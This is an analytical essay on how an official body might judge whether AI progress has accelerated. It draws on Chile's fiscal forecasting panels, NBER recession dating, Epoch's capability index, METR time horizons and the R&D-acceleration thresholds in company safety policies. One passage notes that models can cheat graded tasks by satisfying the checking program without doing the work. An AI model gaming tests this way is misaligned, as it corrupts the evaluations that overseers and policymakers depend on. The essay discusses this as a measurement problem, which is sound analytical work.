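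Libertad y Desarrollo doubted that a council would help much, since several countries with councils had still got into fiscal trouble. It also pointed out that governments tend to regard good shocks as permanent and bad ones as temporary, and both judgements justify higher spending. Better forecasting methods may not remove this bias.

Chile's first fiscal council, created by decree in 2013, had little power. It had no staff or budget of its own, and the finance minister chose its unpaid members. Their job included reviewing the ministry's calculations. *Fiscal Councils* (González, 2024), a presentation by a member of the present council, nevertheless credits the first council with a real advance, because the ministry had never before shared those calculations with an outside party.

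The Autonomous Fiscal Council replaced it in 2019 and, unlike its predecessor, was created by law. The president nominates its five members, and two thirds of the Senate must approve them. They serve staggered five-year terms, and the government can remove them only on grounds set out in the law. The council has its own budget, reports to Congress twice a year and sends observers to the expert consultations.

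Even so, it is small. *Independent fiscal institutions* (Caldera Sánchez, Garda and colleagues, 2024) found that in 2023 it had six full-time staff and an annual budget of about $800,000. Its part-time members had to approve every report, which caused bottlenecks, and it still relied on the finance ministry for administrative work. The same study reviews evidence that European Union countries with an independent fiscal council tend to have more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, though only well-designed councils show these benefits. This is a correlation, and governments that already want honest forecasts may be more willing to create a strong council.

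The council's advice does not bind the ministry. In 2021 the ministry asked it how to improve the estimates of trend GDP and the copper price, received two reports, and kept the existing method. A new government adopted much of the advice the following year. By then the estimates of trend growth had been too high for about 15 years.

### The changes of 2022 to 2025

The council blamed the persistent error in the output gap on the experts' excessive optimism about productivity and on statistical filters that estimated the trend from the GDP series alone. Under reforms that addressed both causes, the ministry now estimates the trend for the current year and the next with a filter that uses several economic variables, and asks the experts only for growth rates in the four years after that. It also removed mining from the GDP measure, because mining output has its own cycle and is a poor indicator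 of the taxes the estimate is meant to adjust.

According to Acevedo Olavarría and colleagues, each committee must also now collect at least 20 projections instead of 12, and the experts must justify their figures in writing. The ministry publishes their arguments without names, so that critics can examine an assumption without putting pressure on the person who made it. The fiscal council must also comment on any extraordinary consultation. Without this check, a minister who disliked an estimate could ask for another at a more convenient time. Dipres records one extra consultation in 2015, when the minister summoned the copper experts after prices had fallen steeply.

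In 2024 the budget office began publishing the computer code for the adjusted balance, so anyone can repeat the calculation. A law passed that year also gave the fiscal council a clearer right to information and required the government to propose corrections when it misses a target. The government had to do so for the first time in May 2025.

A smaller change in 2025 may be the most relevant one for AI. The copper experts had traditionally heard from Cochilco, the state copper commission, before making their forecasts. Dipres describes a Cochilco presentation at the 2022 session, for instance. At the 2025 session the budget director announced that, on the fiscal council's advice, the experts would not consult Cochilco. Chile's finance ministry, the Ministerio de Hacienda, reported that the aim was to avoid possible bias in their estimates. The change went somewhat against what the Corbo committee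 had wanted, which was for the copper experts to receive better information about the market.

A little arithmetic shows why a shared briefing matters. If each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ, then the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

When the experts' errors are unrelated, ρ is zero. The average of 12 experts then has a typical error 29% as large as one expert's, and the average of 20 has one 22% as large. If a common source of information raises ρ to 0.5, these figures become 74% and 72%. Going from 12 experts to 20 then reduces the error by almost nothing, but removing the common source could reduce it a great deal. We don't know whether Cochilco's presentations raised ρ. Even without them, experts who read the same market reports will make related mistakes.

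It will take years to find out whether the forecasts have improved, because they are for the average price over ten years and can't be fully tested until that period ends. The experts also face a hard case now that the copper price has risen sharply. Ortega and Garay (2026), in *Mercado del Cobre*, a weekly report from Cochilco, put the average price for 2026 up to mid-June at $5.93 a pound, 39.3% higher than a year earlier. The OECD finds that the government has consistently overestimated income tax revenue since 2022, but the committees do not control that part of the budget.

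Chile uses a formula instead of experts to decide how much lithium revenue to save. Lithium revenue rose suddenly after 2021, and the metal has no transparent market price from which to forecast a long-run value. The government therefore compares each year's lithium revenue, as a share of GDP, with its average over the last five years. It saves anything above the average and makes no adjustment when revenue falls below it. The method is crude, but it requires no forecast, so a minister cannot influence the result by choosing the forecasters.

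### Waiting for the data

The Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when American recessions began and ended. It avoids most forecasting errors because it dates recessions only in retrospect. Its members examine monthly figures on employment, income, spending and production, and look for a substantial decline across the economy that lasts more than a few months. They announce a date only when they are confident that they will not have to change it in light of later data. The table lists the committee's announcements since its creation in 1978, with delays in months.

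| Recession | Start announced | Delay | End announced | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to July 1980 | June 1980 | 5 | July 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 to November 1982 | January 1982 | 6 | July 1983 | 8 |
| July 1990 to March 1991 | April 1991 | 9 | December 1992 | 21 |
| March to November 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | July 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 to June 2009 | December 2008 | 12 | September 2010 | 15 |
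| February to April 2020 | June 2020 | 4 | July 2021 | 15 |

The committee has never revised one of these dates. To achieve this, it waits an average of about seven months before announcing the start of a recession and 15 before announcing the end. The recessions of 1990 and 2020 were already over when the committee announced that they had begun. Its verdicts are useful to historians and to economists who test forecasting methods, but a government that waited for them before responding to a recession would often respond too late.

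The committee takes longer to date the end of a recession than the start because it has to rule out a relapse. In April 2010 it declined to name an end date, although most indicators had been improving for months. Five months later it announced that the recession had ended in June 2009, and added that any new downturn would count as a separate recession. This came close to judging that the recovery would last, but the committee did not promise that it would. It had reason for caution, because in July 1981 it announced that the 1980 recession had ended a year earlier, and it later dated the start of the next recession to July 1981.

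### Why estimates of the present keep changing

A body that cannot wait has to estimate the trend from the data available at the time. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, measured how much such estimates are later revised. They applied several standard methods for estimating the American output gap to the data available at successive past dates, then compared the results with estimates for the same dates made from the full later record. The revisions were of the same order of magnitude as the gap itself, so an economist who estimated that output was 2% above trend might later learn that it had been on trend. The revisions were also persistent, so an estimate that was too high in one quarter was likely to be too high in the next.

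Statistical agencies' later corrections to their figures explain only some of the revisions. Orphanides and van Norden repeated the exercise with the final, corrected data but cut the series off at each past date, and most of the revisions remained. The main difficulty is that a trend is much harder to see at the end of a series than in the middle, where there are observations on both sides. At the end, a few strong years could be the beginning of a faster trend or the top of a boom, and only earlier data are available to tell which.

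They also found that methods that added information from inflation were no more reliable than methods that used output alone. Chile's new filter also uses several variables, but it differs from the methods they tested, so their result does not show that it is unreliable. The result is still a reason to wait for a record of real-time estimates before concluding that the 2022 reform has removed the old bias.

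### What carries over to AI

No one appears to have applied these cases to a body that judges AI progress, so this comparison is an inference. The easiest part of Chile's system to copy is its procedure. A panel on AI could ask each member how fast a named index will rise over the next three years, drop the extremes, average the rest and publish the result with the members' reasons. People already survey AI experts for forecasts, but no budget or regulation changes automatically with the answers. Chile's budget does depend on its panel's figures, which gives outsiders a reason to check them and governments a reason to tamper with them.

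The episode of 2009 suggests that tampering would occur outside an independent body's own estimate. If a law limited the pace of AI development and an independent panel estimated that pace, a government or company that wanted a different result could change which models count or how the estimate translates into a limit. A body for AI would therefore need some control over the whole calculation, and its designers would have to decide on this safeguard among others.

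The decision about Cochilco also has a clear parallel here. AI companies know more than anyone else about their unreleased models and their plans for computing power, so a panel would want to hear from them. But if every member heard the same company presentation before making a forecast, the panel's average could simply reflect the company's opinion, with a smaller margin of error. Members could submit estimates before and after the briefing, which would at least show how much it had changed their forecasts.

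Orphanides and van Norden's test would also work for AI. A researcher can remove every model released after a given date from an index of AI capability, estimate the trend again, and compare it with the trend from the full data. A body that published these comparisons for a series of past dates would let readers judge how far to trust its latest figure.

There is much less data on AI, however. American recession records go back to the 1850s and cover more than 30 business cycles, so the NBER's members have seen many false starts. Useful measures of general AI capability cover only a few years and perhaps one or two changes in the pace of progress. Orphanides and van Norden found large revisions even with decades of quarterly figures, and there is little reason to expect smaller ones for AI.

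AI capability also lacks an agreed unit of measurement. Copper has a price in dollars per pound, which traders set publicly every day, so anyone can check a forecast against the outcome. Economists argue about GDP, but they agree on most of its definition. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons measure different things on different scales. A panel could forecast one of these measures accurately and still be wrong about the AI progress that matters to planners.

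In Chile, the finance ministry is the institution under scrutiny and also holds the figures, a position similar to that of an AI company. But the ministry must by law give the fiscal council the information it asks for, while METR's study of Anthropic depended on the company's consent.

Copper also differs from AI in a way that makes the Chilean record less encouraging. A high copper price can fall back, so the copper experts estimate a normal level. For AI, the main uncertainty is the rate of improvement, which is closer to the task of the GDP committee, whose estimates were too high for most of two decades. The American committee also has an easier problem than a body for AI would have, because it looks for the month in which output starts to fall. AI capability has kept rising, so a body for AI would have to detect a change in how fast it rises.

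The speed of AI progress also affects how long such a body could reasonably wait before making a judgment. At the pace of 2024 and 2025, time horizons would grow 64-fold during the NBER's longest delay of 21 months.

Chile's lithium rule offers a fallback when nobody can forecast with confidence. If an AI capability index had risen 15 points a year for five years and then rose 30, a rule of this type would accept 15 points as the established pace and treat the other 15 as provisional. If the index kept rising by 30 points a year, the accepted pace would increase by three points each year and reach 30 only in the sixth year. This slowness is prudent for a finance ministry, because the worst outcome is that it saves too much. A government preparing for more capable AI might be safer assuming, until the evidence shows otherwise, that a faster pace will last.

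## What benchmark trends show

Any rule for accepting a new pace of progress needs a measure of capability that covers many years. Single benchmarks saturate too soon, and they can't measure models far below their level. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would score zero on a hard mathematics test such as FrontierMath. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons are the main attempts to track capability over a longer period.

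### The model behind the ECI

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the statistics behind the index, the predicted score of an AI model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The formula does not use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

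The table applies the formula to GPT-4 and GPT-5 on three invented benchmarks, with α set to 2. The models' estimated capabilities are 1.60 and 2.65, respectively.

| Benchmark difficulty | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 99.5% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 31.0% | 78.6% | 47.6 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 6.3% | 5.5 |

The same gain in capability raises scores much more on a benchmark of medium difficulty than on an easy or hard one. Raw scores on a single test therefore tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then level off, even if capability rises steadily.

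If GPT-4 took only the easiest test and GPT-5 only the middle one, their raw scores of 96% and 79% would make GPT-4 look better. But if a third model took both tests and scored 97.4% on the easiest and 40.6% on the middle one, its results would show how much harder the middle test is. For these two scores, ln(score / (1 − score)) is 3.62 and −0.38. Dividing the difference by α gives a gap in difficulty of 2, which is enough to put GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same scale.

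The researchers estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. On this scale the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or roughly 13 points a year on the public ECI.

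A single number for capability hides differences between kinds of task. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A company that moved its effort towards coding could therefore raise its index score without improving as much elsewhere. *A Rosetta Stone* warns that difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are uncertain and probably too high, because few models have yet done well on them, so the estimates are likely to change as more data arrive.

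### How METR fits a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks in 79 families of related problems. Software engineers typically made about four attempts at each task. METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

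Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to these results, giving less weight to each task in a large family. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 crosses 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% at 27 minutes. Under the formula, those two points imply success rates of about 71% on one-hour tasks and 33% on 16-hour tasks. The curve is so shallow that a small change in success rates can change the horizon a lot.

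METR calculates the trend separately. It plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope of that line.

Nguyen and Fithian also checked whether equal steps on this chart represent equal gains in ability. They estimated how hard each task was for AI and found almost no increase in difficulty between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most record-setting models of 2023 and 2024 had horizons in the 2-to-30-minute range. This problem seems to affect the trend less than the individual figures. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general measure of ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling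 it matched METR's estimates almost exactly. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### The acceleration of 2024

To check whether progress had changed pace, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that each had the highest ECI score to date when released. It then fitted two straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet. In the best fit, the lines meet on 8 April 2024, and scores rise by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The later rate is 1.85 times the earlier one, which Epoch AI describes as an acceleration of 90%.

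Two lines joined at a break always fit at least as well as one line, so Epoch AI compared the two models using two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. The model with a break did better on both, by a ratio of 13.5 on one and 5.7 on the other. Epoch AI also redrew its data at random 2,000 times, and the model with a break did better 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the score. This is fairly good evidence that the pace changed, but the size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve that steepens gradually, which might fit as well as a sudden break.

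Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons from October 2024. This would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

METR's original study of March 2025, which covered models since 2019, gave a headline doubling time of seven months for AI time horizons. No single number has replaced it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot as it stood before November 2026, and calculations for 2024 and 2025 alone give about 3.5 months.

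Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The table shows the doubling time between pairs of models, calculated from METR's estimates as Epoch AI reproduces them.

| Period | Growth in time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 (davinci-002) to March 2023 (GPT-4) | 0.15 to 5.4 minutes | 6.5 months |
| March 2023 (GPT-4) to September 2024 (o1-preview) | 5.4 to 22 minutes | 8.8 months |
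| September 2024 (o1-preview) to November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 22 to 289 minutes | 3.9 months |

Progress after September 2024 was more than twice as fast as in the previous 18 months, but only about 1.7 times as fast as between 2020 and 2023, so some of the acceleration was a recovery from a slow period. These figures are crude because each rate is calculated from two endpoints, and choosing different models would change them. An official body would face the same problem whenever it chose a baseline trend.

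The faster pace had lasted 20 months by the end of 2025, and outside estimates still put Claude Mythos on the ECI trend in spring 2026. Two years is too long for a brief burst, but the speed-up could still be temporary if it depends on a single technique or on several years of rising investment.

### Why an S-curve and an exponential look alike

A common objection to extrapolating the trend is that technologies often follow an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then a plateau. The usual formula is

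h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the turning point, when h is half of L. Long before the turning point, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters. What remains is L × e^(k(t − t₀)), which is ordinary exponential growth. The table compares the two curves for a horizon that initially doubles every seven months and has a ceiling of 100 hours.

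| Months from the turning point | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| −24 | 9 hours | 8 hours |
| −12 | 30 hours | 23 hours |
| 0 | 100 hours | 50 hours |
| 12 | 328 hours | 77 hours |
| 24 | 1,077 hours | 92 hours |

The curves stay within a factor of two of each other, METR's usual margin of error, until the turning point, so they are hard to distinguish using earlier data. A year after it, they differ by a factor of more than four.

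*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits an S-curve to 15 record-setting models in METR's data, the last of them from November 2025, and puts the turning point on 6 June 2025. It also offers a more detailed explanation, in which a model's horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model (everything except reasoning) and one for what reasoning adds. It estimates that the turning point is November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models were already levelling off when reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept the overall trend going.

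The paper also proves that multiplying several S-curves with staggered turning points gives roughly exponential growth until the last one levels off. A long exponential trend can therefore consist of breakthroughs whose gains each level off, and it lasts as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. The paper leaves it to people who know the technology to judge whether another will come.

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl draw the opposite lesson from the rise of reasoning. They note that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs, and take this as a sign that developers have more techniques to find. Both sides agree that reasoning drove the fast growth, but disagree about how likely another advance of that size is.

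The paper's fit also depends heavily on how it measures error. The paper fits its simple S-curve by minimising squared errors in minutes, so the longest horizons have nearly all the influence. A 20% error on the 162-minute horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in the data, counts about 900 times as much as a 20% error on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so equal percentage errors count equally. The apparent bend therefore depends largely on a few models from the second half of 2025, when the record rose only from 137 minutes in August to 162 in November. The paper cautions that comparing the two kinds of fit is not fair, and that it tested its curves only on the data used to draw them. It presents the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, which it does not rule out.

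### What later results show

The simple S-curve implies a ceiling of about three to four and a half hours, a prediction that anyone can check. A curve of this kind reaches half its final height at its turning point, which here falls in June 2025. METR measured OpenAI's o3 at 91 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 at 137 minutes in August, and the fitted curve passes within about five minutes of a typical data point. Its height in June must therefore have been roughly between those figures, and the ceiling is twice that height.

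Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the paper's data, with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20, so it was still compatible with the paper's implied ceiling of about four hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Even the low end of that interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling, which is therefore no longer tenable. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in May, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

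Forecasters who expected the exponential to continue were also too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra of METR forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a 20th percentile of 15 hours. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) judged these figures much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

The version with two S-curves is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and METR's old chart ends two months earlier, in May, with Mythos. In this version, reasoning could at most double its contribution after June 2026 and base models would have little left to add, so longer time horizons would soon require a new breakthrough.

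So far the evidence is against that plateau. Newsroom America reports that METR published results on a harder set of tasks in November and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Base models have also started to improve again, at least at OpenAI. The company's pretraining loss was flat for a long time, which fits the paper's account of the past, but thezvi points to a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards, which OpenAI measured on a small amount of text. Unreleased models at Anthropic also continued the rise. Progress on tasks that a computer can check had not levelled off by November 2026, though that is only a few months after the projected turning point.

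### What can look like a change of pace

A saturated test can also make a trend much harder to measure, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, because failures set the upper limit on the estimate of its ability. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or less. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, and the resulting interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress.

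The central estimate of 12 hours was twice the previous record, which GPT-5.2 had set two months earlier. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quoted METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy", and concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

Benchmarks would take longer to saturate under a stricter standard of success. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's tasks leave plenty of room for improvement if a model must succeed 80% or 95% of the time. But different standards can lead to different verdicts on the same model. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% reliability, while its time horizon at 80% was about the same as that of older models.

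Replacing a worn-out set of tasks can also change the measured trend. METR (2026) introduced a larger suite in January and recalculated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available or would have needed different software. The new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals, but those intervals are wide enough that the slope could still have changed. If a new suite lowered the horizons of two-year-old models by 20% and raised those of the newest by 20%, a seven-month doubling time would become six months without any change in the models.

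Better prompting and tools can produce a similar jump. Marcus attributes much of the recent advance to code interpreters, automatic checking and "harnesses", the software that runs a model and gives it access to tools. The gain is real because users can do more with such a system, but adding a good set of tools once would probably produce a level shift. Its effect is hard to separate from that of better models in the index, because many of the scores Epoch AI collects from other sources come from tests that used different software for different models.

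A reasoning model can also score higher if it does more computation before answering. Epoch AI's data show that the ECI and METR use different settings. GPT-5's ECI score comes from its high reasoning setting and its METR horizon from the medium one. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ECI allowed 32,000 tokens of reasoning and METR allowed 16,000. A tester who raised the setting from one model to the next would overstate how fast the models themselves were improving. Developers can get real gains this way, but each increase makes an answer more expensive.

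Models can also cheat. A program marks METR's tasks, so a model that satisfies the program without doing the work counts as successful unless someone notices. If cheating raised a model's success rate on eight-hour tasks from 45% to 50%, and its curve were as shallow as Opus 4.5's, its measured horizon would be 8 hours instead of 5.7. If newer models cheated more often than older ones, the trend would steepen without a matching gain in ability. Bengio and colleagues add that score gains from training for the tests do not always carry over to real use.

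Some apparent gains are due to chance. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human volunteers compete publicly, and let each spend up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to have made progress until METR checked more carefully and found only random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

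Errors in the human times affect the time horizons more than they affect the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with several treatments of those times. Counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could move them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that shortens every horizon by the same proportion lowers the line on METR's chart without changing its slope.

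An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it had, the times recorded for long tasks would be too short, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than METR estimated.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR responded to saturation by adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Kinniment and colleagues published results on 20 November covering public models and abilities relevant to AI research. The new tasks bring the measure closer to the work that matters for accelerating AI R&D, but make it harder to keep consistent, because a task that takes weeks is expensive to time even once and a program often cannot mark an open-ended answer.

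The models did much worse when the work required judgement. In one exercise they designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America links the difference to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. It works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and less well for decisions such as which research direction to pursue, where success is slow to appear or hard to define. If training mainly improves performance on tasks that computers can check, a benchmark made of such tasks will show faster progress than a broader one would.

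Critics had long complained about this limitation. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argued that METR's tasks were contrived and its human sample small and biased. METR had acknowledged that the tasks involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of limited resources, and rarely penalize mistakes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared such measures with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The tasks that AI could handle in real research were much shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. In OpenAI's data, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations implied.

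Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of the real projects a company can hand over to AI. It is weaker evidence that progress has slowed, because it covers one company over four months and compares measured work with a projection.

The longer tasks will also make later trends harder to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI will stay the same beyond the current range, which ends at about 30 hours. If tasks of 50 to 200 hours turned out to be about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could quadruple a model's horizon from 50 to 200 hours. To recognise this, a body judging the trend would need results for each task as well as the overall horizon.

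## How soon a change of pace can be detected

Even with results for every task, a body judging the trend would have to wait for new models before it could tell that progress had sped up. Real data contain only one fairly clear change of pace on which to test detection, the acceleration of 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore also tests detection on artificial data, in which the researchers chose when progress sped up.

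### Detecting an artificial acceleration

In the paper's example settings, the simulation starts with 600 invented AI models released at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Each model has a true capability close to a rising straight line. At a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, the line becomes two, four or eight times as steep. The researchers also invented 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rises at a constant rate throughout.

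Each model gets scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, calculated from its capability and the benchmarks' difficulty with the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The researchers dropped scores below 5% or above 95%, which reveal little about ability. The detection method uses only the remaining scores, as an outside observer would have to. It estimates each model's capability, selects the frontier models, and fits two straight lines that meet at the date that gives the best fit. If the second line is steeper than the first by more than a set ratio, the method reports an acceleration.

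When noise was moderate and the pace doubled for every model, the method detected the change two to three months after it began. Larger accelerations hardly shortened the delay, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps most of the delay comes from waiting for enough new models to appear, and a steeper trend does not make them appear sooner.

Noise had the largest effect. Increasing it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The share of models that sped up came second. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, and the second case may be the more realistic one if a single company learns to automate its research before the others. (The paper's appendix gives the smaller share as 10% instead of a quarter.)

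The method also raised many false alarms. When the researchers ran it on data with no acceleration, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. One likely reason is that the method estimates the break date from the same data. Two or three scores near the end of a series that are high by chance can form a steep line, and the method can place the break just before them.

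A false-alarm rate of 38% makes a single alarm weak evidence. If the pace doubled in one period out of five and the method never missed a doubling, 100 periods would produce 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so only about 40% of alarms would be right. *A Rosetta Stone* therefore recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations for people to investigate, and suggests that better statistical techniques could reduce the false alarms.

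The researchers also ran the method on real benchmark scores. It placed a break in April 2024, with progress of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95. The method's threshold was 2, so it would not have reported the one acceleration that most analysts now accept. A slightly lower threshold would have detected it but also produced more false alarms.

### Why real detection would take longer

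Two to three months is probably optimistic. The example settings assume 60 new models a year, all close to the trend. Their typical distance from it is 0.05 units, or about one month of progress at the historical rate. The real data contain a similar number of models a year, but many are small or cheap models that were never near the frontier. Epoch AI found only 17 record-setting models in four years, about one every three months. Three months after a real change of pace, an observer might therefore have only one new record, which could come from a faster trend or from an unusually good model.

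The printed formula for the simulation also adds noise only to models released before the break. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but if the code did the same, the faster trend was unrealistically easy to detect.

Errors in the artificial scores are independent of one another, so they tend to cancel out as the number of models grows, but errors in real scores often affect many models at once. If testers adopt better software for running AI agents, most new models gain a few points together, and more data of the same kind will not remove this error. Real scores also take time to appear, and companies may use a model internally for months before outsiders can test it.

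The most important simplification is that every simulated acceleration continued until the end of the data. The researchers never inserted a burst that faded after six months, so their results show how soon a method can detect a change of pace, but not how soon anyone could know that the change will last.

### What AI companies count as a dramatic acceleration

The safety policies of three leading AI companies already include thresholds for the acceleration of AI R&D. Crossing one is supposed to lead to stronger precautions.

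Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company crosses its threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capability. The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the increase, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

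Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the pace means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power. Doubling the pace means making two normal years' progress in one. Because each year's progress multiplies what came before, the yearly gain becomes 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. On the ECI, which rises by a roughly constant number of points a year, the same doubling would turn a yearly gain of 15 points into 30. Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the pace, since twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

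The wording of the threshold has changed twice since February 2026, when the policy defined it as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it addressed a harder case, in which AI tools make research much faster but other obstacles keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the obstacles might continue to offset the help from AI. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

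Under the July version, the company must judge, for its own models, whether an acceleration is likely to lead to further acceleration. This is close to judging whether the acceleration will last.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, which a model can meet by showing either of two signs. The early sign is an AI agent that does research better than people can. The late sign is a model that brings about a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at the faster pace. If a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

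The several-month condition helps avoid mistaking one quick release for a new trend, but a company could make a lot of progress before meeting it. At four weeks per generation, a company would produce about three generations in three months, compared with about 15 months at the 2024 pace. Even a pace that lasts several months may not meet the "sustainably" requirement, because the company might be using resources it cannot replace.

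This threshold may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said there was preliminary evidence in August that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the framework's separate Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

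Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to models from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has the least specific threshold. A model crosses this threshold if its use has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The framework recommends stronger security for such a model but does not define "substantially" or say which historical period to use.

| Company | Required pace | Baseline | Duration |
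|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 times | Expected pace, and fastest extended pace, without significant help from AI | No minimum stated |
| OpenAI | 5 times | 2024 | "Several months" |
| Google | "Substantially" faster | "Historical rates" | None stated |

To apply these thresholds as written, an outside body would have to make choices that the companies have left open, so two bodies could reach opposite conclusions from the same scores.

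### The five-times rule

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a common minimum for all three companies. A company would cross it when a model caused progress to run at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. Companies could still adopt stricter limits.

The proposal depends on a calculation that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are equivalent because each puts a company one year ahead of the trend. A company gets that far ahead by making two years' progress in one year, which is twice the normal pace, or 15 months' progress in three months, which is five times the normal pace. Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold threshold as the common minimum because it requires more advanced AI, so a company that already accepts either threshold should be able to accept it.

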